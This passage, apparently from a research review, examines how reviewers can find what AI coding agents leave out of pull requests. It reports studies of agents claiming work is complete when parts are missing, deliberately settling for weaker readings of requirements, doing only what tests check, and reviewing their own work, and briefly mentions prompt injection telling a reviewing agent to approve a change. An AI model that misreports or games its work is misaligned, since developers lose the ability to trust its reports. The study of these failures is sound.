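| 8. The help pages describe it | The contribution guide | Whether the help text can follow in a later pull request |

The code could still fail the two explicit requirements even if the agent's test passes. The test has only one user, so it would pass even if the export included everyone's invoices. It would also pass if the export stopped after 100 rows.

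The table firmly supports the fifth requirement. A customer called "Smith, Jones and Co" will take up two columns unless the export puts quotation marks around the name, and no customer wants that. The fourth requirement is much less certain. Someone who filters the page to unpaid invoices and clicks Export probably expects only those, but "export their invoices" can just as well mean all of them. If the customer export ignores filters, a reviewer might treat that as a precedent or as an old mistake.

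Drafts aren't in the table because none of the company's written sources covers them, so a reviewer can only ask.

Such disagreements also arise over much more detailed tasks. In one task that Yao and colleagues audited, users could direct CSV output to a file by typing a label, a colon and the file's name. The description was unclear about what should happen if the name contained a colon. Many agents' changes failed in that case, and Yao and colleagues blamed the description instead of the agents.

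To save work, they also tried an audit that reused tests prompted by one agent's change to judge other changes for the same task. It rejected 1,863 changes, but the full audit had rejected only 49 per cent of those. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified descriptions. Two reviewers who had only the invoice prompt could easily disagree as much.

### Reading the prompt before the agent starts

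Supporters of perspective-based reading can reasonably reply that the technique was made for finding gaps in specifications, so a reader could apply it to the prompt before the agent starts instead of to the code afterwards.

A reader in the tester's role would try to write a test, and would have to decide which invoices to put in it and which of them the file should contain. Those decisions raise the questions about filters, empty lists and drafts. Whoever wrote the prompt could answer them in a few minutes, and the reviewer could then check the pull request against the written answers. Templates for this already exist. GitHub's Spec Kit, which *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) uses for its experiments, has sections for acceptance scenarios, edge cases, functional requirements and assumptions, among others.

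Some evidence suggests that asking first helps, although agents did the asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs on Upwork, each worth at least 4,000 US dollars. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, another AI agent that had the complete requirements. A third agent checked the client's replies. Once the coding agent stopped asking questions, it had to build the software alone, and it passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test.

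Li and colleagues also ran two models without any contact with the client, and again with the complete requirements from the start:

| Model | No contact | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For both models, asking questions closed more than half the gap between no contact and complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67 per cent of the tasks after asking.

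The gain would probably be smaller for the invoice export. The agents were building new applications, and those without client contact often could not learn how the tests would run the software or what output would pass. An agent that adds a feature to an existing application can work out much of that from the code. The simulated client could also answer every question, whereas the person who typed the invoice prompt may never have thought about filters. And the agents had explicit instructions to ask questions, which makes them quite unlike Claude Code in everyday use.

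A longer specification doesn't guarantee better code, either. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) includes an example of a model that wrote correct code only after the researchers removed an important constraint from the prompt. This is a reason to be careful about what goes into the prompt, but a weak reason not to write the answers down, because the reviewer needs them even if they don't help the agent.

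A more serious limit is that reading the prompt reveals only some of the gaps. A tester couldn't tell from "Let users export their invoices as CSV" that there is an audit log to consider, or that the page loads 100 invoices at a time. Finding these gaps requires knowing the code or looking at it. Some requirements also emerge late. In the real conversations behind the SWE-Clar tasks, an average of 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

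Even a complete list of requirements would not make the later review unnecessary. Li and colleagues had each model answer questions about 512 requirements and separately tested its code against the same requirements. For 6 to 8 per cent of them, the model explained the requirement correctly but its code failed the tests. Reading the prompt beforehand could give the reviewer of the invoice export something to check against, but somebody would still have to check that the code writes to the audit log.

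## How agents leave work unfinished, and how people do

One objection to transfer was that the old scenarios are based on people's mistakes, so a reader who follows one would miss whatever agents do differently. This matters only if the scenario depends on how people err, which only some do, and if agents leave out different things from people. There is little evidence on whether they do, because hardly anyone has counted what agents and people leave out on the same kind of work.

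### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Much of the software research on human error starts from the psychologist James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990). As Nagaria and Hall explain in *How Software Developers Mitigate their Errors when Developing Code*, the book mainly distinguishes errors in planning from errors in carrying out a plan. Planning errors are called mistakes and come from not knowing something. Errors in carrying out a plan are either slips, which are careless actions such as hitting the wrong key, or lapses, which are failures of memory.

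Suppose a person writes the invoice export and leaves out the audit log entry. This is a mistake if they didn't know about the log, or a lapse if they meant to add the entry later and forgot. The diff looks the same either way. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) similarly concludes that people who look only at a finished spreadsheet will probably miss many or even most errors, so they should examine the requirements and design too.

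Reason's list of eight kinds of error in routine work includes two kinds of omission. A person may believe a task is further along than it is and skip a step, or an interruption may make them forget one. Nagaria and Hall asked 27 professional developers for examples of all eight kinds. The developers most often blamed the complexity of their working environment, then poor concentration. One described answering an email and then forgetting what they had been about to do. Interviews can't show how often developers omit steps, though, because developers can't report omissions they never noticed.

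### Looking for the error behind the defect

Mahaju, Carver and Bradshaw (2023), in *Human Error Management in Requirements Engineering*, describe an inspection method called error abstraction, which they credit to Lanubile and others. Researchers in this field call a failure in somebody's thinking an error and the resulting defect a fault. The inspector finds some faults in the usual way, works out which error probably caused each one, and uses those errors to look for more faults.

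Walia and Carver compiled a list of such errors, the Requirements Error Taxonomy. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) quotes their reason for reviewing 149 papers, which was that classifying faults had been useful but faults still occurred, so research should turn to the errors that caused them. Mahaju and colleagues object that the taxonomy lacks a strong basis in human error theory. *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* (Anu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by adding detailed classes to Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes.

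The experiments on requirements documents are encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Human Error Taxonomy during Requirements Inspection*, Anu, Walia and colleagues found that inspectors using the newer taxonomy found more faults, and found them faster, than those using Walia and Carver's. In *Error Abstraction Accuracy and Fixation during Error-Based Requirements Inspections*, the same group reports that adding error abstraction had significantly improved ordinary inspection. But the people who designed the method also ran these experiments, and Ciolkowski found signs of researcher bias in work on perspective-based reading, so these results call for caution too.

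A reviewer could use error abstraction on the invoice export. After noticing that nobody updated the help pages, the reviewer might conclude that the developer stopped thinking about the feature once the button worked. The reviewer would then look for other things a developer does after that point, and might find that the audit log entry is missing.

The objection to transfer is strongest for error abstraction because that technique, unlike perspective-based and defect-based reading, requires the reader to guess what the author was thinking.

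### Where people leave things out

Human error theory can also predict where an omission will occur. Huang (2026), in *Advancing Software Dependability through Understanding Human Errors*, gives a rule for what psychologists call a post-completion error. People tend to omit a step if:

1. the task has a main part and a further step,
2. the main part doesn't need the further step, and
3. the further step comes last.

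People sometimes forget a last step once they have done the main task, as when they take their cash from a machine and leave the bank card behind. In a programming contest, Huang asked 55 people to write a program that printed a nested pattern of a Chinese character, with a blank line after each pattern. Twenty-three of them left out the blank line. The written task included it, so an inspector would have found no gap in the specification. Huang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Two Requirements Scenarios That Trigger Human Errors in Software Development*, point out that conventional quality standards for requirements don't address requirements that trigger this kind of error.

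For the invoice export, the main part is a file with the right invoices. The file works without an audit log entry or a help page, so a developer would probably leave both until last. The rule therefore predicts that people will forget these two of the eight requirements more often than others, such as the CSV format.

Agents seem to leave out much the same things. The small models that He and colleagues tested were much worse at duties such as changelog entries than at conventions about how the software behaves. A person who forgot the Jinja changelog entry would have made a textbook post-completion error. The comparison is imperfect, because the contestants had the blank line in front of them, whereas most of the agents' task descriptions did not mention the conventions that applied. An agent that omits a changelog entry nobody asked for has arguably made a mistake rather than a lapse.

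Both people and language models also leave debugging code behind. Huang counts it among the results of post-completion error. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found hardcoded debugging more often in code from three language models than in human-written code. A model presumably doesn't forget to tidy up the way a tired person does, but the reviewer can look for the leftovers in the same places.

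Agents may instead leave work unfinished because of how they are trained. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team rewards a model during training when its code passes tests, and warns that tests cover only a small part of what people want. A model trained this way might learn to do only the work that tests check. That would also explain missing changelog entries, because tests rarely check for them.

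The two explanations lead to different predictions about a final step that tests check. A person may well forget to print the blank line, but a model with extensive practice at matching expected output should print it. Nobody appears to have compared people and agents on such a step. If training is the better explanation, a reviewer of an agent's work should concentrate on whatever the tests don't cover, wherever it comes in the task.

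### What developers object to

The largest study of agents' failures in ordinary use comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. After a second pass to remove unsupported cases, 16,118 episodes remained. When two people checked 200 of these, they judged 93 per cent to be genuine. An episode can involve more than one problem:

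| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.9% |

Omission isn't one of the categories, and missing work could fall under several of them. The closest thing to a count is the overlap between two categories. In 27.6 per cent of the episodes where an agent misreported its work, it had also broken an instruction. Typically, it reported that it had met a condition when something was visibly missing. These overlapping episodes make up about 6 per cent of all episodes, or roughly 1,000.

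Some of these failures look like human mistakes. An incomplete request caused 44 per cent of the episodes in which agents misread what the developer wanted. In one, the developer wanted separate pages of results, but the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. A human colleague given the same request could easily have done the same.

Broken instructions made up a larger share, 49 per cent, in sessions run from the command line. Tang and colleagues connect command-line use with broader, delegated tasks, so these sessions are the closer comparison for an agent that works alone and then submits a pull request. In one episode, a developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

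The overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while failures to follow instructions and misreporting grew as a share of the total. Both may still have become less common. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 5 per hundred messages while misreporting rose from 20 to 30 per cent of them, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages. Because the mix changed, a scenario based on last year's faulty code could easily emphasise the wrong problems.

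The causes were much harder to establish than the problems. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause in only 65 of them. The cause remained undetermined in 27 per cent of all episodes, and in 48 per cent of those where the agent had misreported its work. These labels came from the conversation, which a reviewer of a pull request often can't see. Error abstraction would therefore be difficult to use on agents, even for someone with a good theory of how they fail.

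The study also misses any problem that the developer didn't object to in writing, which may be because they fixed it themselves or never noticed it. Work that an agent leaves out without saying so must be among the problems least likely to appear in these data, so the shares are a better guide to what developers catch than to what agents leave out.

### Reports of finished work

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at the misreporting. They started with 1,221 annotations from Tang and colleagues and kept the cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Because the two studies share some data, their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

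Of the 339 classifiable disputed claims, 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. In the largest subtype, overstated completeness (110 claims), the agent reported a job as complete although a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, the software failed to behave as promised under some condition. In 56, the agent treated a limited check or a finished step as proof that the whole job worked.

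In one case of overstated completeness, a developer wanted people to choose a domain from a dropdown list instead of typing it. The agent changed a form and the code behind it, ran a build that succeeded, and reported "All changes are in place". But separate controls on the same page, for adding and editing entries inline, still used text boxes. Every line the agent wrote could have been correct and the work would still have been unfinished, because the agent hadn't touched those controls.

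In a case much like the invoice export, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The diff showed the higher limit the user wanted, but the page's search still requested 100 results each time. That overrode the new default, so the user would still have seen only 100 results.

This taxonomy consists of problems that users caught and agents admitted, so its proportions may be wrong for problems in general. It may underrepresent problems like a missing audit log entry, which might never come up in the conversation, relative to problems that are easy to see, like a missing dropdown.

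Yang and colleagues therefore took a separate random sample that did not depend on complaints. One researcher compared the claims in 435 work reports with the session records, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent, and three or more in 57. That rate is far higher than the rate of mismatched pull request descriptions that Gong and colleagues found, mainly because checking each claim against the session reveals problems that Gong and colleagues' score can't detect.

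The 37 per cent is not a rate of unfinished work. It includes reports with wrong counts or faulty technical explanations, some of which described usable work. It also leaves out any omission the report doesn't cover.

Reason's first kind of omission, in which a person believes a task is further along than it is, fits the dropdown case well. Developers surely also tell colleagues that something is done when it isn't. But no study seems to have checked several hundred of their reports against a record of what they did, so nobody can say whether 37 per cent is high.

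### Settling for a weaker version

Some omissions are deliberate. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe cases in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for how people settle for a good enough option.

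Their main example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into structured objects. The task was to handle input in which some fields fail to convert. A method called `refine` had to fix the failed fields with new data while preserving the fields that had already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. It then preferred to merge all the old and new data, partly to keep error messages that the task didn't require. The merge could overwrite fields that had already converted. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

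To see how common this was, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they wrote any code, on 113 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. A message that claimed to come from the project's maintainers asked where the agent had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, agents reported satisficing in 61 tasks, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. Wang and Zhang sorted the reasons into four types, and the older scenarios contain something close to each:

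| The agent's reason | Luna | DeepSeek | Closest match in the old scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 | The tester asks whether a programmer could read it another way |
| Some situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 | Lahtinen's verifier looks for unusual cases |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 | The tester asks what would count as passing |
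| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 | The tester asks whether another requirement would give a contradictory test |

This is some of the best evidence against the claim that old scenarios would miss agents' failures. The questions were about how people might misuse a vague requirement, and agents appear to misuse one in the same ways. A tester who made up a case for `refine` would have a good chance of including a field that had already worked, and would then see the new data overwrite it.

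The count of 105 out of 113 tasks for DeepSeek's model is based on agents' reports and does not establish that the model let down its users in all 105. The message invited agents to report choices that let users down, and the count includes cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI systems labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the items on which they disagreed. Nobody checked whether the final code broke each requirement.

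At least some of the choices mattered. When agents using Luna had to report their choices and then reconsider them against the task, the share of tasks they passed rose from 44 to 50 per cent. In a single run without the pretence that the agent was advising the maintainers, asking directly did not improve the pass rate. A reviewer who just asks an agent what it skipped may not learn much.

The DeepSWE tasks also had detailed descriptions. An agent can satisfice only on stated requirements, and the invoice prompt has very few. It could still do so there if it considered fetching every invoice, decided that few customers have more than 100, and exported only the first page.

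### A comparison with people

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) made the most direct comparison between agents' and people's pull requests. Dautovi and Wu matched each of 1,454 pull requests by agents with one by a person in the same project, submitted within 90 days and as close as possible in size. They then looked for four kinds of work and, for each, evidence of the corresponding check, such as a unit test for a change to a module's logic. Their tool used a language model to judge three of these pairings of work and check, and a fixed rule for the one about unit tests.

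Before the main analysis, Dautovi and Wu had registered the prediction that agents would more often submit work without evidence of the check. The tool found the opposite on every pair:

| Work and its check | Check missing, agents | Check missing, people | Tool's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
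| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Module design and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

The last column gives good reason to distrust the middle two. Dautovi and Wu required the tool to reach 80 per cent agreement, on each pair, with two people's labels for 25 pull requests, and it fell well short. The two people hardly agreed with each other either (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so their labels can't show how accurate the tool is. When Dautovi and Wu ran the tool again on the same pull requests, its verdict changed in a quarter of comparisons.

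The language model may also have responded to how the pull requests were presented. Agents linked 29.7 per cent of their pull requests to an issue, compared with 11.6 per cent for people, and more often included changes to tests. The rule for unit tests ignores the wording of the description. Under that rule, agents had a matching test 6.1 percentage points more often than people. The gap shrank to 3.1 points when Dautovi and Wu adjusted for linked issues and size, and could then easily be due to chance. It disappeared when they also adjusted for whether the change included tests.

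Even a perfect version of this tool would not measure completeness. The invoice export changes the application's logic and comes with a test, so the unit test rule would count it as properly matched, even though the test covers only two invoices and one user. VeeReview therefore gives little reason to think agents' work is more complete than people's. It does count against the assumption that agents are obviously worse, because the researchers expected that result and didn't get it.

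Cotroneo and colleagues also compared code by people and models, using more than 500,000 samples. They found different defect profiles in the two, and they suggest that existing ways of classifying defects may reflect assumptions about how people make mistakes. The models, such as ChatGPT, wrote short pieces of code and didn't work as agents with access to a whole project. The study used automatic tools to search the code for known bad patterns. Such tools can flag a network request without a time limit, because most requests need one, but they can't flag a missing audit log entry that only a particular company requires.

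No study has given people and agents the same tasks and counted what each left out. Tang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang studied only agents, while Huang's experiments involved only people. Agents' omissions may be very different from people's, but so far the evidence shows only that agents omit things, often while reporting success, and that several of their patterns have obvious human counterparts.

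### What a reader could catch

A reviewer can decide which scenarios to keep without settling that question, just by asking whether a procedure would lead the reader to each kind of omission. The sorting below follows from how the procedures work, and no experiment has tested it on agents' code.

| Pattern | Example | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| **An existing scenario covers it** | | |
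| Part of the job is missing | Only one of the page's controls became a dropdown | In the user's role, try every way of doing the task |
| A condition is missing | The page still loads only 100 results | In the tester's role, make up a case with more than 100 |
| The agent chose a convenient reading | `refine` overwrites fields that had worked | In the tester's role, look for other readings and test them |
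| **It needs a new question** | | |
| A duty after the main work is missing | No changelog entry | Compare the change with the project's rules |
| A check proves less than the report claims | A test with a stand-in for the real service | Compare the claim with what the test ran |
| The agent ignored an instruction | A small database change became a migration | Compare the change with every instruction in the session |
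| **The diff doesn't show it** | | |
| The work went to the wrong place | A fix on another branch | Check what the pull request contains now |
| A result was not what the agent reported | Filtered output from a code checker | Read the full output |
| The agent dropped a better option | The first plan for `refine` | Read the agent's reasoning, if anyone kept it |

The first group is larger than the objection to transfer would suggest. Missing parts and missing conditions account for a little over half of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, although a reader in the user's or tester's role would not see all of them. These scenarios also need a reference. A reader who didn't know that the developer wanted dropdowns everywhere could try the old text boxes, find that they work, and move on. Readers may also miss an omission even when a procedure points to it. The Brazilian students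 missed most of the omissions in their documents.

The second group involves things the earlier readers had no reason to check. Authors at Bosch didn't hand over a confident summary of tests with their code, so no scenario had readers check such a summary against the tests. In one of the cases from Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it alone, with a stand-in for the program it plugs into. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should now start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. A reader could see the stand-in by opening the test, but would first have to wonder what the test had left out.

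For the last group, even a patient reader with a good scenario would find no sign of the problem in the changed lines. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main project, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so none of the work reached the pull request. The user noticed only because the pull request page still showed conflicts.

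## Whether people or reviewing agents should do the reading

A procedure for finding omissions is useful only if someone has time to carry it out. If people don't, other agents could do the reading. Monperrus goes further and argues that mandatory human review should end.

### The case against human review

Research at Microsoft and Google found that code review has four overlapping goals: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can serve all four at lower cost.

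Human reviewers are fairly easy to match at finding defects. Most of their comments concern style, small improvements and the author's intent, and one article about Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs". A person reads a diff, whereas an agent can load the whole file, the tests, the history of each function and the documentation, then write a fix and test it. An agent also works equally carefully at any hour. Automatic tools already enforce much of a project's style, and agents can extend this to naming and idiom. Agents can also explain a change to anyone who asks, which may teach people more than a busy colleague's comment.

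The other half of the argument concerns teams that let agents write the code but require people to review it. Agents' code can be plausible and consistent and still contain errors that only a full test run or a systematic analysis would expose. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it. The agents also produce more changes for the same number of reviewers, so the queue grows, people read each change less carefully, and the team overestimates how safe its code is.

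Human review also takes a lot of time. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on it, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. As agents catch more defects, a human reviewer has fewer left to find but takes just as long to look for them. Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes is no longer worth doing.

Under this proposal, an independent agent would review each change, and a person would step in when agents report uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold. Because a single agent may silently miss a defect, Monperrus suggests requiring several agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree before a change is merged. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, where text hidden in a change instructs the reviewing agent to approve it.

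The point about false security is persuasive, because the developers who reviewed changes to jEdit found few defects with or without guidance. The claim that agents serve every goal is weaker. Monperrus gives no separate argument for team awareness and admits that teams may lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge. The paper's most direct evidence that agents are capable comes from tests of whether they can fix reported bugs, which is a different skill from noticing what somebody else left out.

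Monperrus would also still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The invoice export is a change of the last kind, as are probably many others that start from a one-line prompt. Somebody would have to recognise these changes, and an agent without access to a requirement has no obvious reason to report uncertainty about it.

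### Checks that replace reading

A less drastic option is to keep people in charge but have them read less code. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) compare this with the history of compilers. Once FORTRAN translated programs into machine code automatically, checking every instruction became less practical. Over the following decades, programmers came to rely on standard test suites, randomised tests and eventually compilers with proofs of correctness. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the analogy is limited, since a coding agent has to infer what a vague request means and may modify its own tests.

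One study examined a production platform for a healthcare practice that agents had built for a woman with no formal training in software engineering. She couldn't usefully review the code, so she approved each plan, had a separate agent review the change in a fresh session, tried the result on a private copy of the site and decided what went live. She was also wary of the tests ("I don't trust a test just because it passes"), so her workflow included recreating faults to confirm that the right tests failed.

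This worked well for features she could try herself, but the clearest failures were in things she couldn't see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nothing reported it. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted.

This is a single case, but the problems in the invoice export would divide in much the same way. Anyone who downloads the file can see the drafts in it, but a missing audit log entry will go unnoticed unless somebody looks for it or writes a test. Someone has to decide that exports need a log entry before anyone can write that test, so a team that stops reading code has to read its prompts more carefully.

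### How people review agents' changes now

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.38 per cent of them. Other agents alone reviewed about 23 per cent, and at least one person helped review the remaining 16 per cent. The data don't include people who read a change and approved it without comment, so people may have read many more of the pull requests.

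The 61 per cent figure also depends heavily on which projects are in the data. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71.08 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 65.48 per cent of the people's received a review. By subtraction, about 74 per cent of agents' pull requests in the other repositories received no review. The 61 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that reviewers neglect a change because an agent wrote it.

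Within the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of pull requests, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Among the pull requests that received a review, people reviewed 25.21 per cent of the human-written ones without agents, but only 8.08 per cent of the agent-written ones. In about a quarter of their comments on agent-written pull requests, people told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check.

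Practice has probably changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to close to the rate for people's pull requests, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. However, for 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

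The developer who wrote the invoice prompt knows the task best, but if they didn't think of drafts while writing it, they may not think of them an hour later either.

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When reviewing agents' code, 63 per cent compare the output with the requirements and 56 per cent inspect the diff. Only 21 per cent rely on another developer and 12 per cent on another AI tool. Of those surveyed, 51 per cent find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 per cent agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up. In addition, 41 per cent often see agents claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken.

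Yet when a pull request contains a lot of AI-written code, 57 per cent of the developers surveyed look harder at whether the change is unnecessarily large or complex. That concern is reasonable, but it won't help them find a missing log entry. The respondents came mainly from LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Reviewers also limit the effort they will put in. The 239 practitioners who answered the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were more willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a rationale, evidence of testing and someone who would own the code afterwards.

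### What three readers would cost

No one has measured how long perspective-based reading takes on agents' pull requests, but it can be roughly estimated. If one reader needs 30 minutes for a 160-line change, which is near the fast end of the range for the Bosch developers, three readers would need 90 minutes in total. Allowing 10 minutes to combine their lists brings the total to 100 minutes.

If a developer's time costs the company 100 US dollars an hour, this review costs about $167. One person's ten-minute review costs about $17.

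Suppose a team of five developers receives 50 such changes a week. If each developer works 40 hours and spends 10 to 15 per cent of that time on review, the team has 20 to 30 hours for it.

| Arrangement | Hours needed each week |
|---|---|
| One reader for ten minutes on every change | 8 |
| Three readers on every change | 83 |
| Three readers on the five riskiest changes, one reader on the rest | 16 |

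Assigning three readers to every change isn't feasible, because it would take about 46 hours even if each reader needed only 15 minutes per change. Assigning three readers to one change in ten is feasible if somebody can identify the risky changes before reading them closely. The estimate leaves out training, writing the scenarios and the delay while a change waits for its third reader.

The extra $150 per change is worth paying only if the omissions the readers find are serious enough. If they catch an omission that a quick reader would miss in one change out of ten, each one costs $1,500 to find. That is worth paying to stop the export from showing customers each other's invoices, but not to discover that it lacks a help page.

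### How many defects reviewing agents find

Reviewing agents cost far less than people, and the best ones now find many bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark that includes 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its first five findings for 71.9 per cent of the changes. An agent using Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so for 47.7 per cent.

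The 50 per cent detection rate reported for people follows from how the benchmark was built, since half the bugs are by definition ones that reviewers caught. The agent found 64.2 per cent of the other half, the bugs that had got past human review, which is the best evidence yet for Monperrus's view of defect detection. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so there is still some reason to use both people and agents.

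Each agent review cost $2.97 on average and took 9.8 minutes, for changes with a median of 189 lines. Three reviews would cost about $9 and produce about 19 findings in total. If someone spent a minute reading each finding, that would cost another $32, so most of the expense of using three agents would still be a person's time.

Other benchmarks give different results. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agent detected only about a third of the known defects. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), five models running in Claude Code reviewed 265 changes that introduced a security flaw. They found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, depending on the model.

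CRBugBench probably overstates how well agents would find omissions. To trace a bug found after merging to the change that introduced it, the researchers took the lines that the fix altered or deleted and looked up which change had last touched them. This doesn't work when a fix only adds lines, as a fix for a missing audit log entry might. Such bugs are presumably underrepresented in the half that escaped review.

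The agents also did worse on bugs that were not directly visible in the diff. After adjusting for other features of the change, the odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times those of finding one that wasn't. Performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent in two large proprietary projects, where only 22.8 per cent of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects.

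### What reviewing agents comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95 per cent of the agents' opening comments suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. People often did the same, but they also made comments to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something. Comments aimed at understanding made up 31 per cent of people's opening comments on human-written code and 17 per cent on agent-written code.

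People and reviewing agents differ even more clearly in how often they ask questions. About 43 per cent of people's comments on human-written code included a question, compared with about 23 per cent of their comments on agent-written code. For reviewing agents, the figures were about 4 and 2 per cent.

Without a reference, a reviewer can often raise an omission only by asking a question. "Should the file include drafts?" is a useful comment even if the reviewer doesn't know the answer. Agents could surely ask more questions if instructed to, so the low figures may reflect product design more than what the models can do.

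Zhong and colleagues also found that developers adopted 16.6 per cent of agents' code suggestions and 56.5 per cent of people's. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers accepted about 71 per cent of 53,086 comments from agents, but it counted a comment as accepted if a person marked the conversation as resolved, which a developer can do without changing any code. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved towards it. That is the better measure of usefulness, though it misses comments that led to a different fix.

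Agents do not always review independently, either. In 94 per cent of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, the agent was commenting on its own work. Monperrus's proposal requires a separate reviewer, so current practice falls well short of it.

The largest gap between people and AI reviewers on omissions is in Yang, He and Zhou's study of agents' instruction files. Concerns about completeness, where a file lacked a rule, command or example the agent would need, made up 24.6 per cent of people's concerns and 5.4 per cent of AI reviewers'. (The paper's introduction gives these figures for completeness and factual correctness together, but its detailed table gives them for completeness alone.) When the researchers ran three agents on the same files, the best raised only 27 of the 648 completeness concerns people had raised.

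Those numbers shouldn't be applied directly to the invoice export, because instruction files are prose and no test can show that a rule is missing. The same paper cites much better results on ordinary code, where single tools recovered 20 to 32 per cent of human reviewers' concerns in one benchmark. Still, a reviewer needs to know the project to notice either a missing rule or a missing audit log entry.

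### Giving agents the perspectives

A team could have agents take the roles of tester, user and maintainer. This would save people most of the time the reading takes, and agents can draw call graphs without getting tired. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one agent reviews a change for defects, robustness and style, and another for maintainability, performance and extensibility. A supervising agent then combines their comments and removes any that are redundant or unsupported.

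Regnell and colleagues found no significant difference between what human readers detected in different roles. When the same model plays every role, there is even more reason to doubt that roles help.

The closest test used design documents instead of diffs. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 public documents. Three omitted a decision, three contradicted requirements that appeared only in the conversation behind the document, and three were visible in the document itself. A plugin from Google put each document through five stages of review by agents with different personas, then merged their findings into one report. For comparison, a single agent with the same model and no persona reviewed each document three times.

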